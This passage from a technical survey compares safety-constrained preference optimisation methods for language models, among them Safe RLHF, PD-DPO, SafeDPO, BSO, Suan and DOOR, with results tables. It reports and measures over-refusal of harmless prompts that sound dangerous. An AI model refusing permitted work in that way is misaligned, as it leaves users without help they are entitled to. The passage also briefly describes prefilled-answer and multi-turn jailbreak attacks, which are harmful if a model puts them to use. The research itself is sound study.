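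The version for language models is much simpler. It starts from a policy trained at a multiplier of 2 and runs for 20 short steps, using a fixed set of 1,024 examples with only one mark per response. A single mark would imply an infinite estimate of harm, so the method clips the estimate to a fixed positive or negative value. In effect, the estimate tracks how often annotators call responses unsafe, not how harmful they are.

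The developer's threshold therefore isn't a limit on measured cost. On Alpaca-7B, a threshold of 1.16 gave an average measured cost of −12.2, 1.20 gave −10.1, 1.28 gave −3.0 and 1.40 gave −0.8. Reward rose from 1.4 to 8.1 over the same range. The threshold smoothly controls the trade-off between reward and cost, but a developer has to find a suitable value by trial and error, much as with a fixed weight.

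### PD-IPO limits how often a response is judged worse

PD-IPO, from the same paper, keeps IPO's reward, which is a response's chance of being preferred to a rival. It defines cost similarly, as a response's chance of being judged more harmful than a random response from the reference model. Without ties, the reference model's average cost is 0.5. A limit of 0.4 therefore means that annotators should judge the policy's responses more harmful than the reference model's at most 40 per cent of the time.

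This limit is easy to interpret, but it depends on the reference model, and a very harmful reference model makes it easy to meet. The cost also can't exceed 1, so a response slightly worse than everything the reference model produces has the same cost as a catastrophic one.

After training a helpful policy with IPO, the method minimises a squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\Delta_r-\Delta-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]\Big)^2\right],$$

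where $a$ is the estimated chance of being judged more harmful, and the gaps now compare $y$ with $y'$. Wei and colleagues prove bounds on the true chances, and the number of possible responses enters these bounds only through its logarithm. The proof, however, assumes a set of comparisons for every possible response. The experiments used 1,000 comparisons per estimate, far more than an ordinary preference dataset contains.

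Wei and colleagues compared several methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate helpfulness and safety labels. They scored the outputs with the reward and cost models published with Safe RLHF. SafeDPO, another baseline, targets individual unsafe responses.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: cost | Llama-3-8B: reward | Qwen2.5-7B: cost | Qwen2.5-7B: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.9 | −5.3 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
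| PeCAN | −0.5 | −5.0 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| SACPO | 0.2 | −1.4 | −6.8 | 2.3 |
| SafeDPO | −13.0 | 1.1 | −8.1 | 0.8 |
| PD-DPO, multiplier 1 | −5.6 | 3.6 | −5.1 | 4.8 |
| PD-DPO, multiplier 3 | −13.6 | 2.6 | −8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, multiplier 0.75 | −16.1 | 6.2 | −17.1 | 3.2 |

PD-IPO's lead is large, but its extra comparisons gave it much more information than the other methods had. PD-DPO and SACPO use the same loss, so the loss can't explain the gap between them. SACPO's original settings correspond to a multiplier of 4, which should have made it safer than PD-DPO with its multiplier of 3. However, the listed settings give SACPO batches four times as large, so it probably made far fewer updates in the single pass over the data. PeCAN also looks undertrained. Its scores barely differ from the starting model's, and Wei and colleagues cut its learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.000001, the value they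 used for every method on these two models.

Each result comes from one training run. PD-DPO and PD-IPO also used fixed multipliers here, so the table compares trade-offs between reward and cost but doesn't test whether either method can meet a limit.

### Optimistic updates make the last policy usable

PD-DPO's guarantee applies to a mixture of the policies from every round, not to the final policy alone. To run this mixture, a developer would have to store every policy and choose one at random for each response. In practice, developers deploy a single model. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) address this gap in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*.

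The policy and the multiplier can oscillate because each responds to the other. When harm is above the limit, the multiplier rises, the policy becomes safer, the multiplier falls, and the policy may become more harmful again. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player chooses $u$ to raise the product $uv$ and the other chooses $v$ to lower it. If both take ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1, they spiral away from the solution and are 64 per cent further from it after 100 steps. Their average position can still be close to the solution.

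The game exaggerates the circling because it has no KL penalty to damp it. Huang and colleagues also show that the multiplier converges if the policy is exactly optimal for each value the multiplier takes. The risk of circling comes from updating the policy and the multiplier together before either has settled, as Safe RLHF does.

The optimistic method computes each update twice. It first predicts the next policy from the previous multiplier, and the next multiplier from the previous policy's cost. It then returns to the starting point and uses these predictions to make the actual updates. Updating the policy and multiplier each with a prediction of the other suppresses the circling. An extra KL term keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

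Li and colleagues prove that the final policy converges to the constrained optimum if the policy can be any distribution. They assume Slater's condition, bounded scores and a reference model that gives every response at least a minimum probability. For a real network, the final policy approaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The method needs a trained scoring model for every objective and constraint, and it enforces the limits on those models' scores.

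### Do the guarantees concern true cost?

A policy may meet a limit on learned cost but still exceed the same limit on true cost. The methods differ in which of these costs their theory covers.

| Method | Models needed | Source of the multiplier | Cost covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model, policy | Updated during PPO | No guarantee for the trained policy |
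| C-DPO | Reward model, cost model, policy | Updated after each DPO run | Learned, with unlimited relabelled data |
| SACPO | Helpful policy, final policy | Chosen by the developer | True, if the multiplier is nearly right |
| MoCAN | Reward model, safety model, policy | Computed before training | True, up to model error |
| PeCAN | Helpful policy, safe policy, final policy | Computed before training | True, up to error in the implicit rewards |
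| PD-DPO | Helpful policy, final policy | Updated from safety marks | True, for a mixture of policies |
| PD-IPO | Helpful policy, final policy | Updated from comparisons | True chance of being judged more harmful, for a mixture |
| Optimistic updates | One scoring model per goal, policy | Updated with predictions | Learned |

The guarantees on true cost depend on labels that show how large the costs are. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that the usual Bradley–Terry cost models fail to capture these sizes and can dangerously understate the most severe costs, even when they rank costs correctly. Suppose 90 per cent of responses have a true cost of −1 and the rest have a cost of 12. The average is then 0.3, which breaks a limit of zero. A cost model that assigns the severe responses a cost of 5 instead of 12 still ranks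 every response correctly and classifies each one correctly as safe or unsafe, but its average is −0.4, so the policy appears to meet the limit.

Their remedy adds a margin to the cost model's loss on unsafe examples, and they prove that this gives those examples higher learned costs than the standard loss does. This reduces underestimation, but too large a margin would overstate the costs. They studied control tasks such as robot navigation, where one collision can lead to others and costs are often extreme. It is not known whether harm in language model responses follows a similar pattern, but every method that learns costs from comparisons can underestimate them in the same way.

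Other researchers have replaced the average constraint, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of these methods. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, to account for uncertainty in the estimated cost. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so many harmless responses can't offset a few very harmful ones.

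## How are individual unsafe responses ruled out?

Unlike an average constraint, a per-response constraint prevents what Peng, Guo and colleagues, in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call safety compensation, where harmless responses make up for harmful ones. It keeps the RLHF objective but requires

$$c(x,y)\le 0\quad\text{for every response } y \text{ that the policy can give to any prompt } x,$$

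where a positive cost means that a response is unsafe, as in Safe RLHF. The exact solution removes the unsafe responses from the reference model and reweights the safe ones by $e^{r/\beta}$ as usual.

In the three-response example, suppose only the most harmful response counts as unsafe. The average limit leaves that response with a probability of 11 per cent. The per-response constraint reduces this to zero, and the other two responses get 38 and 62 per cent. Expected reward falls only from 0.66 to 0.62.

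### A penalty in place of a ban

A language model can't implement this solution exactly, because it gives every token, and therefore every response, a positive probability. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, therefore analyse a version with a finite penalty $C$. Let $s(x,y)$ be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-C\,s(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

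In the example, the unsafe response has a probability of 53 per cent with no penalty, 2.0 per cent at a $C$ of 4 and 0.005 per cent at a $C$ of 10. It approaches zero as $C$ grows but never reaches it. Kim and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe response is at most $\epsilon$ whenever

$$C\ge(r_{\max}-r_{\min})+\beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

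Here $\delta$ is the lowest probability, over all prompts, that the reference model answers safely. In the example $\delta$ is 0.8 and rewards range from 0 to 2, so a $C$ of 7.5 is enough to keep unsafe responses below one in a thousand. If the reference model answered some prompt safely only once in a thousand attempts, the bound would require a $C$ of 15.8.

A finite $C$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier on the share of unsafe responses, so the resulting policy also solves a problem with an average constraint. This constraint is still stricter than Safe RLHF's limit in two ways. Responses are marked only 0 or 1, so a very safe response can't offset an unsafe one. The bound also holds for each prompt separately, so safe responses on other topics can't make up for unsafe responses on a dangerous one.

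### From safety marks to a loss

The penalty is a second score, $g=-C\,s$, so the margin derivation used for length and ratings applies directly:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta-C(s^--s^+)\big)\Big],$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the marks of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The margin is $C$ if only the dispreferred response is unsafe, $-C$ if only the preferred one is, and zero if their marks match. Training needs no reward or cost model.

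Suppose beta is 1, $C$ is 4, and annotators find an unsafe response more helpful than a safe one at odds of 3 to 1. Relative to the reference model, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the unsafe response over the safe one by

$$3\times e^{-4}=0.055,$$

so the unsafe response ends up about 18 times less favoured. At a beta of 0.1, this factor is raised to the tenth power, which makes the response about 4 trillion times less favoured.

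As with MODPO, reaching this optimum requires labels in both directions. If each pair has only one label, three-quarters of such pairs push the policy towards the unsafe response. A larger $C$ weakens that push but doesn't reverse it. At a $C$ of 30, the initial gradient weight is about $10^{-13}$, so these pairs have almost no effect on the policy.

Kim and colleagues tested this loss by adding a safety margin to DPO trained on ordinary helpfulness labels. A margin of 10 raised the share of safe responses only from 38.6 to 51.6 per cent.

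### SafeDPO changes the labels

SafeDPO reverses the push by editing the data before training:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

An infinite penalty would produce these same labels, because any safe response would always beat any unsafe one. The order of two unsafe responses doesn't matter because the ideal policy gives neither.

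SafeDPO then adds a margin to the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the optimum. After the swap, the safe response is always the preferred one in these pairs, so the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap between the safe and unsafe responses widens, with or without a margin. The margin keeps the gradient weight high for longer. With the paper's settings, a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 10, the weight stays above one half until the gap reaches 100, whereas without a margin it drops below one half as soon as the gap is positive.

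Kim and colleagues ran their main experiments with Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs. They scored answers to about 800 test prompts with a reward model, a cost model and GPT-4. They also used XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a character in a video game. They scaled helpfulness so that the supervised model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10.

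| Method | Helpfulness | Safe, by cost model (%) | Safe, by GPT-4 (%) | XSTest: safe on harmful prompts (%) | XSTest: refused harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 45.5 | 53.0 | – | – |
| DPO on helpfulness | 10 | 37.6 | 43.4 | 14.5 | 0 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 0.5 | 75.7 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 4.0 |
| DPO, pairs with unsafe preferred response removed | 9.1 | 49.8 | 58.7 | 26.5 | 0.4 |
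| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 84.5 | 3.2 |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6 | 96.1 | 86.0 | 2.4 |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 100 | 12.4 |

Removing the pairs with an unsafe preferred response helped only a little, so the swapped pairs are essential. The ordering of the pairs seems to matter more than the other details of SafeDPO. DPO trained on harmlessness labels with a margin of 10 produced 93.9 per cent safe responses and scored 3.4 for helpfulness, not far below SafeDPO's 97.2 per cent and 4.9 in the same test.

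The score of 100 per cent depends on the judge. Five human annotators read two answers from each model to 100 test questions and marked 94.3 per cent of SafeDPO's answers as safe, compared with 93.2 per cent for Safe RLHF and 43 per cent for the supervised model. So SafeDPO greatly reduced unsafe answers but did not eliminate them. The annotators found only 50 per cent of SafeDPO's answers helpful, compared with 87 per cent for the supervised model, though they were told to count a harmful answer as helpful if it addressed the request.

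SafeDPO's clearest advantage over Safe RLHF is that it trains faster, taking 23 minutes against nearly ten hours for Safe RLHF with its reward and cost models. The helpfulness comparison is less certain, because it reverses under reward models that closely resemble the one Safe RLHF trained against. Under those models, Safe RLHF scores 10 and SafeDPO 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Kim and colleagues reasonably attribute this to Safe RLHF overfitting its own reward model.

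The results were similar for models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, with 95.5 to 97.9 per cent of responses safe. However, a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness. With that margin, the gradient weight stays close to 1, so training keeps lowering the probability of unsafe responses at full strength, which can damage the model's text.

### BSO: other losses with the same optimum

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *BSO* that SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic, and derive it from the penalised reward as above. Their derivation applies to the original helpfulness labels, for which $C$ determines how unlikely an unsafe response should become. It doesn't apply to swapped labels, where the loss on a safe–unsafe pair has no finite optimum for any $C$. Their method, Bregman Safety Optimization, also swaps and drops pairs, so in practice its $C$ has much the same role as SafeDPO's margin.

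The larger contribution is a family of losses. Define

$$R=e^{-\left(\beta\Delta-C(s^--s^+)\right)},$$

which is the odds the current policy implies against the observed label, after allowing for the penalty. Training should match these odds to the odds in the data. BSO measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, the distance between a convex function $h$ and its tangent line. Each suitable $h$ gives a loss that needs only the labels and marks:

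$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BSO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[h'(R)\,R-h(R)-h'(1/R)\big].$$

With original labels, unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, all of these losses have the same optimum. One choice of $h$ gives the logistic loss. The losses differ in how strongly they weight each pair:

| Loss | Gradient weight | When $R=1$ | When $R$ is very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $R/(1+R)$ | 0.5 | Approaches 1 |
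| BSO's default | $(R^{1+\lambda}+R^{-\lambda})/4$ | 0.5 | Grows without limit |

Nguyen and colleagues want to give more weight to pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe alternative, which have a large $R$. But $C$ enters $R$ through an exponential, so a large penalty can make gradients explode or vanish. They therefore rely on the swap to reverse preferences and use what they call a moderate $C$ in the loss.

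Under this formula, the best reported setting, a $C$ of 30 and a $\lambda$ of 0.2, gives a safe–unsafe pair a weight of about $10^{15}$ at the start of training and a pair of safe responses a weight of 0.5. Unless the implementation rescales $C$, safe–unsafe pairs determine nearly every early update, and stability depends on the gradient clipping included in the training settings.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and scored them with the same reward and cost models as Kim and colleagues. In their charts, which don't list exact scores, BSO has the highest reward and the highest share of safe responses on each model, ahead of SafeDPO, SACPO and Safe RLHF. The gain was larger on Qwen. DeepSeek-V4, used as a judge for the Llama models, also ranked BSO first on both measures. However, Nguyen and colleagues searched for good values of $C$ and $\lambda$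 on this benchmark and describe no similar search for the other methods.

Further experiments on Qwen varied $C$ from 5 to 50. Small values left too many unsafe responses. In theory, a larger $C$ brings the policy closer to ruling out unsafe responses entirely, but in these runs values of 40 or more reduced both safety and reward. A $\lambda$ of 0.6 or more made both collapse.

### Suan limits the push

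Training rarely reaches an optimum, so Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, design the gradient directly. They argue that DPO-style losses make models refuse harmless requests and write worse answers because training pushes too hard on pairs that the policy already orders correctly, and because the losses allow likelihood displacement. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}}=-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)}+\tau\right)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y^+,\,y^-\}}\log\cosh\left(\frac12\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

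The first term compares the policy's own probabilities. Its margin $\tau$, set to 1, has the opposite sign to SafeDPO's, so the push fades sooner. The second term pulls each response's probability back towards the reference model's, and this pull levels off when the two are far apart. Here beta, set to 0.1, weights the pull.

Unlike DPO's loss, this loss discourages displacement. In the running example, it is 0.16 for the policy at −49 and −52, and 0.71 for the displaced policy at −55 and −60.

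The same pull keeps Suan from ruling out any response. If the reference model gives a safe and an unsafe response equally often, and their probabilities can move independently, Suan's loss is lowest when the unsafe response keeps 28 per cent of its original probability. SafeDPO's optimum gives it zero probability. Suan's loss also doesn't use safety labels, so the model learns about safety only because Cherednichenko and Klypa built pairs in which the safe response is preferred.

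The comparison covers eight pretrained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on general instructions and then on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The table shows averages over the eight models. The figures for harmful answers are also averaged over four sets of harmful requests, and those for quality over three benchmarks scored by a judge model. OR-Bench, like XSTest, contains harmless prompts that sound harmful.

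| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Refusals on XSTest (%) | Refusals on OR-Bench (%) | Answer quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.8 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.05 |
| DPO | 6.1 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 3.69 |
| IPO | 26.1 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 3.98 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 2.70 |
| Suan | 11.7 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.16 |

Suan has the best balance, but it gave harmful answers about three times as often as SafeDPO and twice as often as DPO. It would probably suit a developer who cares mainly about usefulness, but not one who needs a strict limit on harm.

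The comparison puts SafeDPO at a disadvantage. Some SafeDPO models collapsed, and a model that writes nonsense also scores well for avoiding harm. SafeDPO's average quality on Gemma-2 was 1.8, below that of the pretrained model before any instruction training. Every method used a peak learning rate of 0.0002, which is 200 times the rate in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained small adapters, which often tolerate higher rates, but a large margin combined with a high rate could well explain the collapse. They also chose Suan's $\tau$ using three of the benchmarks in the final comparison.

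### Separating refusal from unlearning

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) mainly criticises DPO because its gradient weight shrinks too early, while refusals may still be unlikely. In the paper's experiments, DPO made refusals less likely than in the original model when part of a harmful answer was already present.

Their method, DOOR, gives each goal its own term:

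$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi(y^s\mid x,\,y^h_{<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^h\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The first term is supervised training on a safe response $y^s$, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the gap between the safe and harmful responses widens. Some attacks work by getting a model to begin a harmful answer, so the prompt includes the opening tokens of a harmful response, $y^h_{<k}$, to teach the model to stop partway through. The second term is negative preference optimisation, which makes the harmful response less likely. Training on ordinary instructions, with 80 per cent of the total weight, protects the model's other abilities.

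A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens that are more probable under a safety-trained model than under the reference model, such as "cannot" in a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on harmful requests from two safety datasets and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the Llama results. The first three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded. The automated attacks used harmful prompts from a benchmark outside the training data. HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning.

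| Method | Harmful answer already begun (%) | Automated attacks, average of two (%) | Multi-turn attacks (%) | HellaSwag accuracy (%) | XSTest refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 25.3 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| Supervised refusal training | 7.1 | 14.0 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.6 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.4 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.1 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |

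Supervised refusal training, which also used harmful openings, accounts for most of DOOR's advantage over DPO when an answer has already begun. The unlearning term seems to help more against the automated attacks. Neither gave much protection against harmful requests spread over several turns, which the training data didn't include.

The XSTest refusal rates are much higher than in the other papers, even for the original model, so only the differences between methods are useful. DOOR left the rate almost unchanged, while DPO and W-DOOR raised it by 3 to 5 points. On Gemma, refusals didn't increase with longer training and often fell, which suggests that a model can learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming.

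### When marks are wrong or responses are missing

The proofs for SafeDPO and BSO assume correct safety marks, but random errors do less damage than one might expect. Suppose that annotators mark and compare the pair from the 3-to-1 example many times, and that 5 per cent of their marks are wrong. After SafeDPO's swaps and deletions, about 4 per cent of the remaining labels favour the unsafe response. With a beta of 1 and no margin, the optimal policy makes that response only 24 times less favoured than the safe one, as if $C$ were 4.3. With a beta of 0.1, the factor is $24^{10}$, which almost rules out the unsafe response.

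Consistent errors are more serious. If annotators regularly label responses containing subtle medical misinformation as safe, the constraint never applies to them, and training makes such responses more likely whenever they look more helpful than the alternative. Annotators in the Safe RLHF study often disagreed about which of two responses was safer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BSO inherits errors and biases in the safety labels, but neither they nor Kim and colleagues tested training with deliberately corrupted labels.

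The guarantee also requires data that cover the unsafe responses. BSO's proof assumes that every possible response can appear in the data, but each training example has only two. Dropping pairs worsens coverage because prompts with only unsafe responses disappear from training, and these may well be the prompts where the reference model most needs correcting.

*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying one safety signal to every pair leaves a minority of harm categories relatively unsafe, and gives each category its own adaptive margin. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) finds that safety-trained models often refuse without working out why a request is harmful, so indirect or deceptive wording can still get past them. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes severe overfitting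 in DPO safety training and links it to models understanding one response in a pair better than the other.

Even with perfect marks and coverage, a network has to generalise from a limited set of examples. SafeDPO generalised well to XSTest's harmful prompts, giving no unsafe answers according to GPT-5.1, but it also refused 12.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Kim and colleagues attribute these refusals to the hard constraint. But the constraint doesn't exclude safe, helpful answers, so the exact solution would refuse a harmless question only if refusals earned a high reward. The refusals more likely come from the network treating harmless prompts like the harmful ones they resemble.

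A developer could reduce unnecessary refusals without weakening the constraint by adding training prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, each paired with a helpful answer and a refusal. Both responses are safe, so SafeDPO would keep the helpfulness label and train the model to answer.

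## What do rankings and graphs of responses add to pairs?

SafeDPO trains on pairs, like most of the methods described so far. But developers often sample four, eight or more responses to each prompt and score all of them, especially when a program can check the answers. They must then either convert the scored responses into pairs or use a loss defined on the whole set.

### The Plackett–Luce model

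Eight ranked responses contain 28 pairs. A developer can run DPO on all 28, or on only the best and worst responses, which ignores the other six. DPO gives each response one implicit reward, so the preferences it predicts are always transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Pairs* that splitting a ranking into pairs discards transitivity, which is only partly right. The DPO loss does count the pairs as separate evidence, although they all come from one ranking.

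The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. It supposes that annotators choose the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice has a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The substitution that produced DPO works here too, because $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in every reward and cancels from each fraction. With $\rho_k$ as response $y_k$'s log ratio to the reference model, the loss is

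$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\beta\rho_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\beta\rho_j}}\right].$$

With two responses, this is exactly the DPO loss.

The running example can be extended to three responses. Its preferred response, A, has an implicit reward of 0.1, and its dispreferred response, B, has one of −0.4. A third response, C, has an implicit reward of 0 because its probability hasn't changed. Suppose annotators rank the three A, B, C, from best to worst. The exponentials of the rewards are 1.105, 0.670 and 1 for A, B and C, so A comes first with probability 1.105/2.775, or 0.398. B then beats C with probability 0.670/1.670, or 0.401. The whole ranking has a probability of 0.160 and a loss of 1.83.

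The table compares how strongly this loss and three separate DPO losses push each implicit reward up or down.

| Response | Implicit reward | Push from the ranking | Push from three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | +0.60 | +0.85 |
| B | −0.4 | +0.36 | +0.22 |
| C | 0 | −0.96 | −1.07 |

The directions agree, but the pairwise version assigns some probability to cycles, which can't occur in a ranking. If the three comparisons were independent, they would form a cycle 24 per cent of the time, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

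Training on all the pairs in a set of rankings is less efficient than training on the rankings themselves, but with unlimited rankings and a fully flexible policy, both reach the same optimum. This is because, under the Plackett–Luce model, the preference between any two responses follows Bradley–Terry. With either loss, a single ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another.

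### Pairs with no winner

Plackett–Luce and DPO both need a strict order, so a developer has to discard tied responses or invent a winner. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs of similar responses. Their alternative replaces Bradley–Terry with a model in which a tie is a third possible outcome. They try two such models, Rao–Kupper and Davidson. In the first, annotators can't perceive a reward difference smaller than a threshold $\alpha$, which gives

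$$P(y^+\succ y^-)=\sigma(\beta\Delta-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(\beta\Delta-\alpha)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta-\alpha).$$

The loss is minus the log-probability of the recorded outcome. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to log 3, so that equally good responses tie half the time. For the running pair, where $\beta\Delta$ is 0.5, the model predicts a win for the preferred response 35 per cent of the time, a loss 17 per cent and a tie 48 per cent. If annotators record a win, the loss is the DPO loss with a fixed margin of 1.1. If they record a tie, the gradient narrows the gap, with a weight of 0.19. The loss uses the log-probabilities that DPO already computes, so the compute per pair is essentially unchanged.

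To test this on translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO lowered translation quality at nearly every KL divergence from the reference model. Both tie models, trained on the same enlarged data, avoided this drop and matched the quality of DPO trained on clear pairs alone, at a smaller KL divergence. A test on summaries gave the same pattern.

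DPO trained on the same tied pairs did worse, so the benefit comes from modelling ties and not from the extra responses. Modelling ties kept the policies closer to the reference model but didn't raise their peak quality. The policies also learned to recognise ties. At a beta of 0.1, the Rao–Kupper version correctly classified 72 per cent of held-out tied pairs, compared with 62 per cent for DPO trained on the same data and 33 per cent for DPO trained on clear pairs.

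### GraphDPO

Liu and colleagues' method, GraphDPO, leaves ties out of the loss. It represents the responses to a prompt as a directed acyclic graph, in which an arrow runs from each response to every response it beats and no path leads back to its start. There is no arrow between responses that are tied or can't be compared, such as two programs that pass the same number of tests but different ones.

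Let $N(i)$ be the set of responses that response $i$ beats. Each response that beats at least one other has to stand out from the ones it beats:

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\beta\rho_i}}{e^{\beta\rho_i}+\sum_{j\in N(i)}e^{\beta\rho_j}}.$$

The loss for a prompt is the average of these terms. For a strict ranking, it equals the Plackett–Luce loss divided by the number of terms. If A and B are both correct in the three-response example and C is wrong, no term compares A with B. A's term is 0.644 and B's is 0.913, so the loss is 0.78.

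When the responses fall into ordered layers, as in all the experiments, the amount of arithmetic grows only in proportion to the number of responses. The program sums the exponentials in each layer, accumulates these sums from the worst layer upwards, and reuses them for every response in the layer above. For an arbitrary graph, the arithmetic grows with the number of arrows. This saving hardly matters at eight responses, because running the network on each one takes far longer than comparing their scores. The experiments used a simpler implementation, in which the arithmetic grows with the square of the number of responses.

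Liu and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS). Unlike most of the methods in earlier sections, GraphDPO sampled new responses from the policy throughout training. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and every preference method in it had eight responses per prompt.

| Method | What it compares | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
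|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| GRPO | Each response's score with the group average | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO | Best response with worst | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | Full ranking, by Plackett–Luce | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | Full ranking, by weighted pairs | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| MPO | Set of good responses with set of bad | 90.0 | 84.5 | 67.7 |
| SWEPO | The same, with weights | 91.3 | 85.0 | 67.4 |
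| GraphDPO | Each response with all those it beats | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with reference solutions | The same, plus a known correct answer | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

The starting model's score on MATH-500 is very low for a model built to reason at length. Training responses there were limited to 2,000 tokens, so part of every method's gain probably comes from learning to finish within that limit.

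Liu and colleagues also trained PRO and GraphDPO on GSM8K through the same pipeline, with two, four and eight responses per prompt and one random seed. This experiment separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the number of responses.

| Responses per prompt | PRO | GraphDPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.7 | 88.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 88.3 | 92.0 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 88.7 | 92.4 | 3.7 |

More responses helped both methods, but PRO with eight did no better than GraphDPO with two. Liu and colleagues attribute GraphDPO's advantage to its graph, but two responses form only one pair. If one is correct and the other wrong, both losses reduce to DPO's. The losses differ only when both responses are correct or both are wrong, because PRO then trains on an arbitrary order and GraphDPO skips the pair. Such ties must have been common. The starting model solves 81 per cent of the test problems,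 so if the training problems are about as hard, at least two-thirds of its pairs would be tied. More than half of GraphDPO's final lead over PRO therefore seems to come from skipping ties.

Neither mathematics benchmark tests graphs with more than two layers, because answers are only right or wrong. APPS can, because a program may pass only some of the tests, but the starting model's responses formed three or more layers for only 18 per cent of 400 sampled prompts. GraphDPO improved on that model by 17 points on prompts listed as having two layers, 26 on those with three and 36 on those with four or more. Liu and colleagues attribute this trend to the graph's structure, but they compare GraphDPO only with the starting model. Prompts with many partly correct programs may be easier to improve on, in which case any method might show the same trend. The two-layer group also appears to include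 the prompts with a single layer, and the deepest group has just 13 prompts.

*GroupDPO* (2026) supports the view that the number of responses matters more than the exact structure. On mathematics tasks, losses over groups of responses consistently beat DPO on a single pair, but the differences among the group losses were small. The gains levelled off by a group size of 16.

### Listwise DPO with several kinds of preference

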